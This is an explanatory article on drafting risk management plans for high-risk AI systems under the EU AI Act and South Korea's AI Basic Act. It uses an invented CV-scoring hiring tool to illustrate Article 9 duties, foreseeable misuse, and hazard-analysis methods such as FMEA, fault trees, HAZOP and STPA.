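# Risk management plans for high-risk AI systems: listing scenarios, accepting remaining risk, reviewing after release, and what assessment before release can miss

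## What a risk management plan is and which laws require one

A risk management plan for an AI system is a document in which the developer sets out in advance which possible harms it will assess, who will do the work, when and how. The plan also includes the acceptance criteria, which are the rules for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It is one part of a risk management system, the continuing process by which a developer finds, judges, reduces and monitors risks for as long as the AI system is in use. The records of this process, including test results, make up the risk management file.

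Makers of medical devices have worked this way for decades. More recently, lawmakers have extended the practice to AI systems that influence decisions about hiring, lending, medical treatment and policing. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires a risk management system for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, but this requirement will not apply before December 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act has required risk management plans since January 2026. Colorado enacted a similar requirement and then repealed it.

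In an invented example, a company sells a hiring tool that scores 100,000 job applications a year for many employers and advises rejecting 70% of them. If employers always took the advice, they would reject 70,000 applications a year because of their scores, and some of those scores would be wrong. A risk management duty would require the company to work out, before employers start using the tool, how errors could arise, whom they would hurt and how far it can prevent them. The company would then have to keep checking its answers while the tool is in use.

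### From a parsing fault to a lost job

*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (prEN 18228), defines most of the basic terms. A single fault in the hiring tool can show how they relate.

Before the tool can score a CV, a parser has to turn the document into data. Suppose the parser drops part of the work history whenever a CV has an unusual layout. This fault is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. It could remain in the software for months without harming anyone if every CV that arrives has an ordinary layout. Then a qualified applicant sends a CV with an unusual layout, and the tool scores her too low because the parser missed six years of relevant work. She is now in a hazardous situation, a circumstance in which people are exposed to a hazard.

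At this point she has lost nothing. A recruiter who opened her application might notice that the score does not match the CV and invite her to an interview. The harm occurs if the employer accepts the advice and nobody reviews the rejection, because she then loses the chance of a job she was fit for. The sequence from the fault through the low score to the unreviewed rejection is a risk scenario. Other hazards, such as skewed training data, could lead to the same harm even if the parser worked perfectly.

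Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A harm can be much less probable than the fault that causes it. For the hiring tool, the probability of harm depends on how often the parser fails, how often a failure pushes a qualified applicant below the cut-off, and how often nobody catches the mistake. The company could reduce the risk by repairing the parser or by making the tool send every CV with missing sections to a human reader. The risk that remains after such measures is the residual risk.

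The draft standard's definition of harm covers injury or damage to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights. Under *AI Risk Management*, interference can count even if it causes no material loss and the person doesn't know about it. That matters in hiring, where rejected applicants seldom learn why. It is arguable whether a single mistaken rejection meets the definition, because some fundamental rights bind only states, so a private employer cannot breach them. A pattern of mistaken rejections would meet it more easily. If the unusual layout is common among people who studied abroad, the fault could put applicants of some ethnic origins at a disadvantage, and laws against discrimination do bind private employers.

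### A method borrowed from product safety

Most of this vocabulary is older than the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC took hazard, hazardous situation, risk and residual risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who draft safety standards. The term "risk management file" comes from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. CEN and CENELEC changed the definition of harm by adding interference with fundamental rights and removing damage to property and the environment as harms in their own right. A fire in a server room now counts only if it can injure someone or interfere with someone's rights.

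Product safety is about harm to people who use a product or come into contact with it. Many companies use "risk management" to mean controlling threats to the company itself, such as lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity. *AI Risk Management* expressly leaves out risks that organisations face. The company behind the hiring tool therefore cannot rely on its corporate risk register alone. A fault that keeps applicants from getting jobs belongs in the assessment even if no applicant would sue and no employer would complain.

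The borrowed method of estimating probability and severity works better for injuries than for fundamental rights. Engineers can count burns and grade them. The draft divides fundamental rights into absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, and qualified rights, which the law allows to be limited under certain conditions. Whether those conditions are met is a legal question that such an estimate cannot answer. The draft seems to allow for this difficulty, since it notes that severity need not be a number and covers fundamental rights in a separate annex.

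### Which systems are high-risk in the EU

The European Commission's text of *Article 6* gives two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and a third party must check that the product meets the legal requirements (a conformity assessment).

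*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The AI Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law.

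The second route depends on what the system is for. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* has eight areas:

- biometrics, including emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
- education, including admissions, marking and the monitoring of exams
- employment, from job advertisements to dismissal
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
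- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The hiring tool falls under employment, which covers systems that "analyse and filter job applications". A system in one of the eight areas can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists software that schedules interviews, or sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database, as exempt. It lists software that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk, even where recruiters may override it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision.

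Having a human review a hiring tool's output does not in itself exempt the tool from the high-risk category under the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Employment Spotlight*, the draft treats human involvement only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished human work. The exemption is also never available to a system that profiles people, and EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as performance at work. A tool that scores applicants from their CVs would almost certainly count as profiling.

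A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement. The law firm Cooley reports that the Parliament and the Council kept it but simplified the procedure.

### Providers and deployers

The AI Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for non-private purposes. The software company is the provider of the hiring tool, and each employer that uses it is a deployer. The European Commission's text of *Article 9*, current to 27 July 2026, requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, and the provider must build it.

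Deployers have their own duties, listed in the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. An employer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. It must monitor how the tool operates, keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is involved in the decision. If the employer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Some deployers must also do their own assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and the Commission has published a draft questionnaire for this in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

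The example shows why neither party can manage the risk alone. The parsing fault is in the provider's software, which employers cannot repair. The unreviewed rejection happens at the employer, and the provider can issue instructions and offer training but cannot make a recruiter open the application. One employer may see only a few badly parsed CVs a year and assume they are isolated errors. The provider could see the pattern across all its customers if they report what they notice.

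### When the EU duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems in the eight areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its reasons included delays in preparing the standards providers would use to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them.

| Kind of system | High-risk duties apply |
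|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the eight areas, such as the hiring tool | from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| AI in machinery | through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market when the duties begin | only after a significant change to their design |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | by 2 August 2030 in any case |

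The exception for systems already on the market is broad. If the company starts selling the hiring tool before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, Article 9 will not apply to the tool, and the company can keep selling the same version to new employers. Few software products stay unchanged for long, so whether Article 9 applies will often depend on which updates count as significant.

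The risk management duty may also shrink for AI in regulated products. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify when providers can skip parts of the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, because existing product law already protects people equally well.

### South Korea's plan for high-impact AI

South Korea uses the term high-impact AI for roughly what the EU calls high-risk. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide by the US government's International Trade Administration, companies with high-impact systems must prepare a risk management plan and measures to explain results, protect users, ensure human oversight and keep records. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a risk management system but does not mention a separate plan.

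*South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises the draft implementing rules that the Korean science ministry released in September 2025. The final rules may differ. The drafts listed recruitment and loan screening among the fields in scope, so a Korean version of the hiring tool would probably qualify. The operator would have to adopt written policies, name the people responsible, and identify, assess and treat risks from design to retirement. It would also have to keep the records for five years and post the plan's main contents on its website, except for trade secrets. Article 9 does not require publication, so outsiders may find it easier to learn what a Korean plan covers than what a European one does.

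Enforcement has barely started. The International Trade Administration reports that the ministry will generally hold off on investigations and fines during a grace period of at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Routine fines should therefore not begin before early 2027.

### The standards that fill in the detail

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the method to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Providers may show that they comply in another way. If they follow the standards, however, authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standards cover, which gives providers a strong reason to use them.

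One harmonised standard is already in place. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026, on quality management, as the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Quality management covers how the provider organises its procedures, responsibilities and records. The standard helps the hiring tool's company show that it runs an orderly operation, but does not establish whether the company has dealt properly with the parsing fault.

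The European standard on this subject, prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, is still a draft. It went to public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, on 7 May 2026, almost fifteen months after its target date. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the outcome by early December 2026. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, about eight months before the duties begin for stand-alone systems. The Commission would still have to cite the standard before following it gave providers a presumption of conformity. The current text, which may change, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not say what level is acceptable.

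Such choices affect many people who have no seat on a standards committee. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, published a request that the Commission be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

The amended Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 9, but sets no deadline for the general guidelines. Guidelines on combining the Act with existing product law are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties apply to those products. Guidance on monitoring systems after release, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027. A provider like the hiring tool's would then have three months to use it before its duties begin.

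## What the plan must contain and where its boundaries lie

Article 9 requires a process "planned and run throughout the entire lifecycle" of the system, though it does not mention a plan. The provider must document that process, so it can hardly comply without writing a plan. The July 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 9. Some of its ten paragraphs can be read in more than one way, and the reading affects how much work the company behind the hiring tool has to do.

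### Setting up the process

Paragraph 1, in the European Commission's text, requires a risk management system to be "established, implemented, documented and maintained". The AI Act defines none of these words. Legal commentary on the draft Act, which already contained them, gave each a separate meaning:

- The provider establishes the system when the responsible managers approve written policies and procedures for it.
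- It implements the system when staff understand those procedures and follow them.
- It documents the system by keeping an orderly written description that it can show to an authority on request.
- It maintains the system by reviewing it regularly and updating it where necessary.

On this reading, the hiring tool's company could breach paragraph 1 even with an excellent procedure for checking its CV parser, if the developers did not know the procedure existed.

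Paragraph 2 calls for a "continuous iterative process", which means that the provider goes through the same steps repeatedly. Each round has four:

- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that arise when deployers use the system for its intended purpose
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse
- (c) evaluate other risks that come to light through post-market monitoring
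- (d) adopt measures against the risks identified under (a)

Article 9 sets no interval between rounds. The commentary on the draft treated two as the minimum, one during development and another before release. After that, the provider has to decide what will trigger a new round. For the hiring tool, the plan might name a new version of the parser, a first customer in another country, or a month in which recruiters overturn unusually many of the tool's rejections. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) include the choice of triggers among 488 questions for providers of recruitment software, which they drew up with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They have yet to evaluate the questions on recruitment systems in real use. The questions are useful for finding gaps in a plan, but there is no evidence yet that answering them prevents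 harm.

### Known and foreseeable risks

According to the commentary on the draft Act, a risk is known if the harm has already happened or is certain to happen. The risk counts as known if the provider could have discovered this with reasonable effort, even if it didn't. For example, if the press has widely reported that another firm's hiring software marked down women's CVs, a company that provides a hiring tool should treat that risk as known.

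On the same account, a risk is foreseeable if the harm has not happened yet but someone can already identify it. The commentary proposed, as a rule of thumb, that the provider should search harder for a risk when the possible harm is greater. Lawmakers later changed "foreseeable" to "reasonably foreseeable", and some legal scholars now read the phrase to mean that a provider must keep searching only as long as the next search costs less than its expected benefit. On that reading, an expensive search that is unlikely to find anything would be unnecessary, even if the possible harm were grave.

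The two approaches usually lead to the same result, because a search that might uncover a grave harm is also worth more. They differ for severe but very improbable harms. Neither determines exactly when a company should stop searching, since nobody can calculate the value of finding a risk that no one has thought of. The parsing fault is an easy case under both, because anyone who has handled CVs knows that layouts vary, and a developer could run fifty odd-looking ones through the parser in an afternoon. For harder cases, the plan should list the searches the company will carry out and its reasons for considering them enough.

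### Whether the provider must act on misuse

Paragraph 2 treats misuse inconsistently. Step (b) requires the provider to evaluate the risks of misuse, but step (d) requires measures only against the risks identified under (a), which come from intended use. Read literally, the paragraph would require the hiring tool's company to estimate how often employers ignore its instructions and reject applicants automatically, and how much harm this does, but not to act on the estimate.

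Paragraph 5(a), by contrast, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2". This includes all the risks covered by paragraph 2, including those from misuse and those found through monitoring.

The wider reading has better support. Recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 65*, the provider should take measures to mitigate known and reasonably foreseeable risks in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The recital adds that measures against misuse should not require "specific additional training" for the system, although it encourages providers to consider such training. This limit would be unnecessary if providers did not have to take any measures against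 misuse. The narrow reading would also have the odd result that a provider could discover a serious new risk after release, evaluate it under step (c) and have no duty to reduce it.

A careful plan therefore provides for a decision on measures for every risk that the company evaluates, whichever step brought it up.

### Risks that the provider cannot reduce

Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The Commission's original proposal had no such limit. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, asked for it during the negotiations.

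Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that paragraph 3 of Article 9 limits the assessment to problems with a technical remedy. They say the article arguably fails to deal adequately with harms that providers do not foresee and that arise from emergent behaviour and interactions in the real world. They are writing about AI agents, which pursue goals through many steps with little human oversight. A tool that only scores CVs is less likely to produce such surprises, but it can still cause harm that no single customer controls. If most large employers in a town buy the hiring tool, they might all turn away an applicant whom it misjudges, whereas separate recruiters might have disagreed about her. A better parser would make misjudgements rarer, but neither design nor a warning to employers would restore the independent second opinion. The company could therefore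 argue that paragraph 3 puts this risk outside its assessment.

The exclusion is narrower than it first appears, because "adequate technical information" is a broad category. A risk stays in the assessment if a clear warning would reasonably reduce it. The provider must also examine a risk before it can say that nothing will help. Punzi and colleagues ask providers to name the foreseeable risks they cannot reasonably mitigate and explain how they reached that view.

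More seriously, if a risk that nobody can reduce falls outside Article 9, it also falls outside the residual risk that the provider must judge. A system could then pass without the provider counting that risk. One could argue against this reading because paragraph 5 refers to the system's "overall residual risk" without exceptions. But paragraph 3 defines "the risks referred to in this Article", and paragraph 5 is part of the article. No court has ruled on the question, since the duties do not apply yet. The company would do well to keep excluded risks on its list, with the reason for each exclusion, so that managers see them when they decide on release.

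### Measures, acceptance and testing

Under paragraph 4, the provider must consider how its measures interact with the other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy, because one measure can weaken another. If the hiring tool sends every CV with missing sections to a human reader, it avoids some false rejections, but if there are too many of these CVs, recruiters will spend less time on each one and human oversight will get worse.

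Paragraph 5 requires the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole to be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges it. The provider must meet this requirement, and the introduction to *AI Risk Management* also assigns the evaluation to the provider. The company that earns money from the hiring tool therefore decides, at least initially, whether the risk to applicants is acceptable.

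Providers are also fairly free to choose how they calculate risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) report in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Commission has presented no specific methodology for this, either in its original impact assessment or in its later guidelines. They warn of "risk hacking", in which providers use this freedom to get their systems into a lower risk category. They are mainly concerned with classification, but a provider that picks its method after seeing the results can also pick one that puts the residual risk below its own threshold. This is harder to do unnoticed if the plan fixes the method and the acceptance criteria and records the date.

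The rest of Article 9 is easier to apply:

- Paragraph 5 also sets an order for measures. Design changes come first, then controls on what remains, then information and training for deployers.
- Paragraphs 6 to 8 require testing before release, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set beforehand.
- Paragraph 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. For the hiring tool, these could include seventeen-year-olds applying for office apprenticeships and people whose illness has left gaps in their work history.
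- Paragraph 10 lets a provider that already manages risk under other EU laws, such as a bank, combine the two procedures.

### Writing the plan

The contents list of *AI Risk Management* works well as an outline. The table's left column gives headings from the draft standard, some shortened. The right column shows what the hiring tool's company might write under each heading and does not come from the standard.

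| Heading | Possible entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose; reasonably foreseeable misuse | The version of the tool, the jobs and language it covers, the conditions of use, and the misuses to assess |
| Management responsibilities | The managing director approves the acceptance criteria. A named risk manager runs the process and can hold back a release. |
| Competence of personnel | The team includes people who know the parser, people who have worked as recruiters, and a lawyer who knows discrimination law |
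| Risk acceptability criteria | One set of rules for each residual risk and another for the overall residual risk, both dated before the first test |
| Risk identification; risk estimation | The methods, the data and the people outside the company whom the team will consult |
| Test plan | Which CVs the team will use, what it will measure and which results count as a failure |
| Risk management review | Who checks the finished work before release, and what that person must see |
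| Post-market activities | Who reads employers' reports, how often, and which findings start a new round |
| Risk management file | Where staff store the records, and who may change them |

The draft places the policy for setting acceptance criteria under management responsibilities. This is sensible because a development team with a deadline has an interest in lenient criteria. But managers also want the product to sell, so they have a conflict of interest too. Recital 65 partly addresses this by calling on providers to document and explain the measures they choose and, when relevant, to involve experts and external stakeholders. For the hiring tool, these could be trade unions or organisations that help disabled people find work. The plan should name them and say when the company will consult them, because advice given after the design is finished changes little.

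The plan should also state what will count as evidence that each part of the work has been done. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible checks into controls and tests. Controls are organisational arrangements, such as a procedure for handling employers' complaints about misread CVs. Tests measure how the system behaves, for instance how often the parser drops part of a work history. The company needs both, because a test would show how often the parser fails now, and the complaints procedure would help staff notice if it began to fail more often later.

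### The hiring tool's boundaries

Most of the plan depends on the intended purpose, so the company has to settle that early. It decides that the hiring tool is for office jobs and applications in one language. As a condition of use, it also requires a recruiter to read every application the tool recommends rejecting before the employer turns the applicant down.

Each of these boundaries needs more precise wording before anyone can assess the tool against it. "Office jobs" might or might not include a hospital receptionist, or a dispatcher who spends half the day in a warehouse. A list of job titles would settle most such cases. The condition about reading should state that the recruiter reads the application itself, not only the score, and has the authority to overrule the tool.

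The language boundary still includes many applicants who write in the tool's language but did not grow up with it. Many of them studied or worked abroad, so their unfamiliar diplomas and CV layouts also fall inside the boundary. Punzi and colleagues ask providers, among other questions, whether they treat similar qualifications from different countries as equivalent. The company has to answer this even though the tool handles only one language.

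The plan must also specify which software belongs to the system. Suppose the tool relies on another firm's language model to read CVs. That firm could update the model without asking, and the scores might shift. Punzi and colleagues point out that the hiring tool's company would remain responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, although the law entitles it only to fairly general documentation about the model. Under the AI Act, the two firms should set out the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement. If the company cannot get enough information to assess the model, it should record that gap in the risk management file.

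### Foreseeable misuse

*AI Risk Management* adopts the AI Act's definition of misuse as use outside the intended purpose that can result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The draft standard adds that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Recital 65 refers to "readily predictable human behaviour", which includes acting out of haste or habit, or to save money.

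For the hiring tool, the company could expect at least the following:

- Employers reject applicants automatically, and nobody reads the applications.
- Recruiters open each application but simply confirm the score.
- An employer that bought the tool for office jobs also uses it for warehouse staff, drivers or carers.
- Staff run applications in other languages through translation software and then upload them.
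- An employer's own personnel software picks up the scores and hides low-scoring applicants before a recruiter sees them.
- Managers use the tool to score existing employees for promotion or redundancy.

Automatic rejection is the most foreseeable of these. Employers would need more than 5,800 hours a year to read the 70,000 applications that the tool advises rejecting, at five minutes each, and they presumably bought the tool to save that time. Many customers will ignore an instruction that cancels much of a product's benefit.

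Punzi and colleagues ask providers to state how likely each misuse is, what harms it could cause, and where in the system they address it. This is harder than listing the misuses. For example, if recruiters might use a hiring tool to reject applicants automatically, a sentence in the manual warning against it would be a weak safeguard. Requiring someone to open the application before the tool releases a rejection would be a stronger one, though a hurried recruiter could still open it without reading it.

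*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a legal and technical analysis of the Act's accuracy rules, treats providers as responsible for reasonably foreseeable applications but not for arbitrary uses by deployers. If a landlord fed letters from prospective tenants into the hiring tool, the company would not have had to plan for that use. Once monitoring showed that landlords were doing so, step (c) would require the company to evaluate the risk.

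### How a narrow purpose shrinks the assessment

The intended purpose determines which risks the provider must identify under step (a), which test metrics are appropriate and which vulnerable groups it must consider. A provider can save much of this work by defining the purpose narrowly. If the hiring tool accepted applications in five languages, the company would need evidence that the parser and the scores work in all five. A narrow purpose is often good practice, because it rules out uses that nobody has tested.

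The condition that a recruiter reads every rejection, by contrast, leaves the tool assessing the same applicants and advising just as many rejections. The company has only assumed that someone else will catch the mistakes. The applicant with the badly parsed CV loses her chance of the job only if nobody reviews her rejection, and under this condition, skipping that review is misuse by the employer. If providers had to act only on risks from intended use, the company could use this condition to avoid acting on one of the most important harms its product can cause. This is a strong practical reason to prefer the wider reading of the duty to take measures.

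A provider also cannot narrow a system's intended purpose just by declaring limits, because the legal definition covers sales materials and statements as well as instructions and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Limits on use should be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. The guidelines are not binding and deal with whether a system is high-risk, but they also describe the intended purpose as important for judging whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. If the company's sales staff demonstrate the tool on a warehouse vacancy, or promise that recruiters will never have to open a weak application again, its stated boundaries will be hard to defend.

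A narrow purpose also does not necessarily pass the work on to the employer. An employer that ignores the instructions breaches its own duties as a deployer. Under the draft guidelines, it takes on the provider's duties only if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The hiring tool is already high-risk, so an employer that uses it unaltered to select warehouse staff does not clearly fit any of these cases. Unless the provider treats that use as foreseeable misuse, warehouse applicants could face a tool that nobody has assessed for use on them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a deployer becomes a provider.

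## How to list hazards and scenarios

Once the company has set the boundaries of the hiring tool, it has to list the ways the tool could hurt someone within those boundaries. *AI Risk Management* has a clause on identifying hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations, and an annex with examples that providers don't have to follow.

Developers who write down whatever comes to mind will mostly list faults they have seen before. Engineers have developed several methods to make the search more systematic. A team can start from a part that might fail, a harm, a departure from the design, or a decision that someone makes. The starting point affects which scenarios the team is likely to notice.

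### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from the parts of a system to the consequences when they fail. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe five steps, which the hiring tool's company could carry out as follows:

1. Divide the system into parts. The hiring tool has a parser, a scoring model, a cut-off, a screen for recruiters and a connection to the employer's personnel software.
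2. Write down what each part is for. The parser should turn every CV into complete data.
3. List the ways each part can fail (its failure modes), with causes and effects. The parser can drop text, put it in the wrong field or read nothing at all.
4. Rate each failure, usually with scores for severity, probability and detection.
5. Choose measures.

An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. For example, if the parser drops text, the scoring model gives a wrong score. A team that stops at the parser will only have a list of software bugs, so it has to follow the effects upwards until it finds how they affect a person.

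FMEA is good at finding faults in identifiable parts, because the team has to go through every part in turn. The results depend heavily on the second step, where the team states what each part should do, since a part can only fail at something it is supposed to do. If the team writes only that the scoring model should "rank applicants by fit", it may not count undervaluing foreign diplomas as a failure. The team can prevent this by also writing that equivalent qualifications should earn equal scores.

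Sulaman and colleagues point out that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) considers only one cause of an effect at a time. It can therefore miss harms that occur only when two things go wrong together.

### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis works backward from a harm and can handle combinations of causes. The team puts the harm at the top, lists what could cause it, joins those causes with AND or OR, and does the same for each cause until it reaches events that need no further explanation. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015).

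Suppose the harm is that a qualified applicant loses the chance of a job because of a wrong score. This requires a score that is too low and an employer that fails to correct it (N). The low score could arise because the parser drops text (P), because the model undervalues a diploma (D), or because the employer uses the tool for a job outside its purpose (J). The tree is then:

N AND (P OR D OR J)

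In the last step, the team looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. Here they are {N, P}, {N, D} and {N, J}. Because N is in all three, a reliable human review would block every route, while a better parser would block only one. An FMEA table would put P, D and J on separate lines, making it harder to see that they all depend on N to cause the harm.

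The main weakness of fault trees is that the team must already have thought of the harm. A tree for wrongful rejection will not lead anyone to a leak of applicants' health data. Fault trees also treat each event as either happening or not, which poorly describes a review in which a recruiter glances at an application for ten seconds. The method can still be used beyond machinery. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reports that Critch and Russell used fault trees to explore harms from AI to society as a whole.

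### Guide words

In a guide-word method, a team takes each step or flow of information in the design and applies a fixed set of prompts to it. The best-known version is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which Sulaman and colleagues say usually involves five or six analysts and a leader. For the hiring tool's scores, the prompts might produce these results:

- **Missing:** the tool cannot read a scanned CV and sends no score, and the employer's software treats the blank as zero.
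- **Late:** the score arrives after the employer has chosen whom to interview.
- **Reversed:** the software sorts the list in the wrong order, so the strongest applicants appear at the bottom.
- **Other than:** the score belongs to another applicant with the same name.

This is quick, and it helps developers who would otherwise think only of scores that are too high or too low. However, the team looks for departures from the design, so it can overlook a design that is itself harmful. For example, if the company built the tool to prefer unbroken careers, a low score for someone who took two years off to care for a parent matches the design, so the team may not list it.

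### System-theoretic process analysis

Some accidents happen even though every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes car ferries in Washington State that came to a standstill because of rental cars. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, so the ferries' motion disabled the cars and nobody could drive them ashore. Leveson and Thomas argue that methods that split a system into parts cannot find causes like this.

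Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for such cases. It treats safety as a problem of control, so the team studies who or what gives commands and what information those commands are based on. The method has four steps.

First, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. For the hiring tool, one such state is a wrong rejection that stands without review. These states are "hazards" in STPA but are closer to "hazardous situations" in the draft European standard, so a company that uses both should choose one set of terms for its file.

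Second, the team draws the control structure. The provider releases new versions and sets the default cut-off. A manager at the employer decides which vacancies to use the tool for and how much time recruiters have. Recruiters confirm or overturn the tool's advice. The drawing also shows what each party learns afterwards. The employer finds out how well its hires perform, but almost never how well the rejected applicants would have done.

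Third, the team considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For a recruiter who can overturn a rejection, they are:

- She does not overturn a wrong rejection.
- She overturns rejections when she shouldn't, for instance only for applicants from her own university.
- She overturns a wrong rejection too late, after the employer has filled the post.
- She stops too soon, reading the first fifty rejected applications and confirming the rest unread.

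Fourth, the team asks why someone might act in these ways. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, explains that a controller bases its actions on a model of the process it controls, and that accidents often occur when the model is wrong. A recruiter who has read two hundred rejections and agreed with nearly all of them will conclude that the tool is usually right. She may well be correct, but if she then stops reading, she will miss the exceptions. She won't discover them later either, because she won't hear how the rejected applicants did elsewhere.

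In this scenario the software meets its specification, so an FMEA of the software alone would miss the problem. If the team counted the recruiter as a part, it might record "does not read the application", but could easily blame carelessness and prescribe a reminder. STPA leads the team to the missing feedback. It also shows that a more accurate tool could make the problem worse, since recruiters would have less reason to read applications.

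STPA depends heavily on the drawing in the second step. If analysts leave out a job board that filters applications before they reach the tool, they will not examine any of the job board's decisions. The fourth step is difficult for beginners. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for it, to help those who get stuck and to make gaps easier to find.

### Six scenarios for the hiring tool

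The table shows some of what the company might record after using both FMEA and STPA.

| Method | Hazard | Hazardous situation | Harm | Persons affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The parser drops part of the work history when a CV has an unusual layout | A qualified applicant gets a score that ignores years of relevant work | She loses the chance of a job she is fit for | Applicants with unusual CVs, many of whom studied abroad |
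| FMEA | The scoring model gives unfamiliar diplomas too little weight | Equally qualified applicants get different scores | Applicants lose job chances, possibly through ethnic discrimination | People who trained abroad |
| FMEA, with the guide word "missing" | The employer's software treats a missing score as zero | The software hides an applicant from recruiters | The employer never considers the application | People who send scanned or photographed CVs, for instance because they have no computer |
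| STPA | Recruiters stop reading rejections because the tool is usually right | A wrong rejection reaches a recruiter who confirms it unread | The applicant loses a chance that a reader would have given her | Anyone the tool misjudges, and most of all groups it misjudges often |
| STPA | The employer can fill a post before recruiters have reviewed the rejections | A recruiter discovers a wrong rejection after the interviews | The applicant loses the job even though someone noticed the mistake | Applicants for posts that employers fill quickly |
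| STPA | Managers can switch the tool on for jobs outside its purpose | The tool judges warehouse applicants by their fitness for office work | Suitable applicants lose the chance of work | Applicants for warehouse, driving and care jobs |

The rows can overlap. If the parser misreads an applicant's CV and the recruiter has also stopped reading, her case belongs to both the first and the fourth scenario. The company should record such links, or it could later count the same harm twice.

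### Catalogues, incidents, attacks and consultation

A team can use the four methods without leaving its own office. Other sources bring in knowledge that it may not have.

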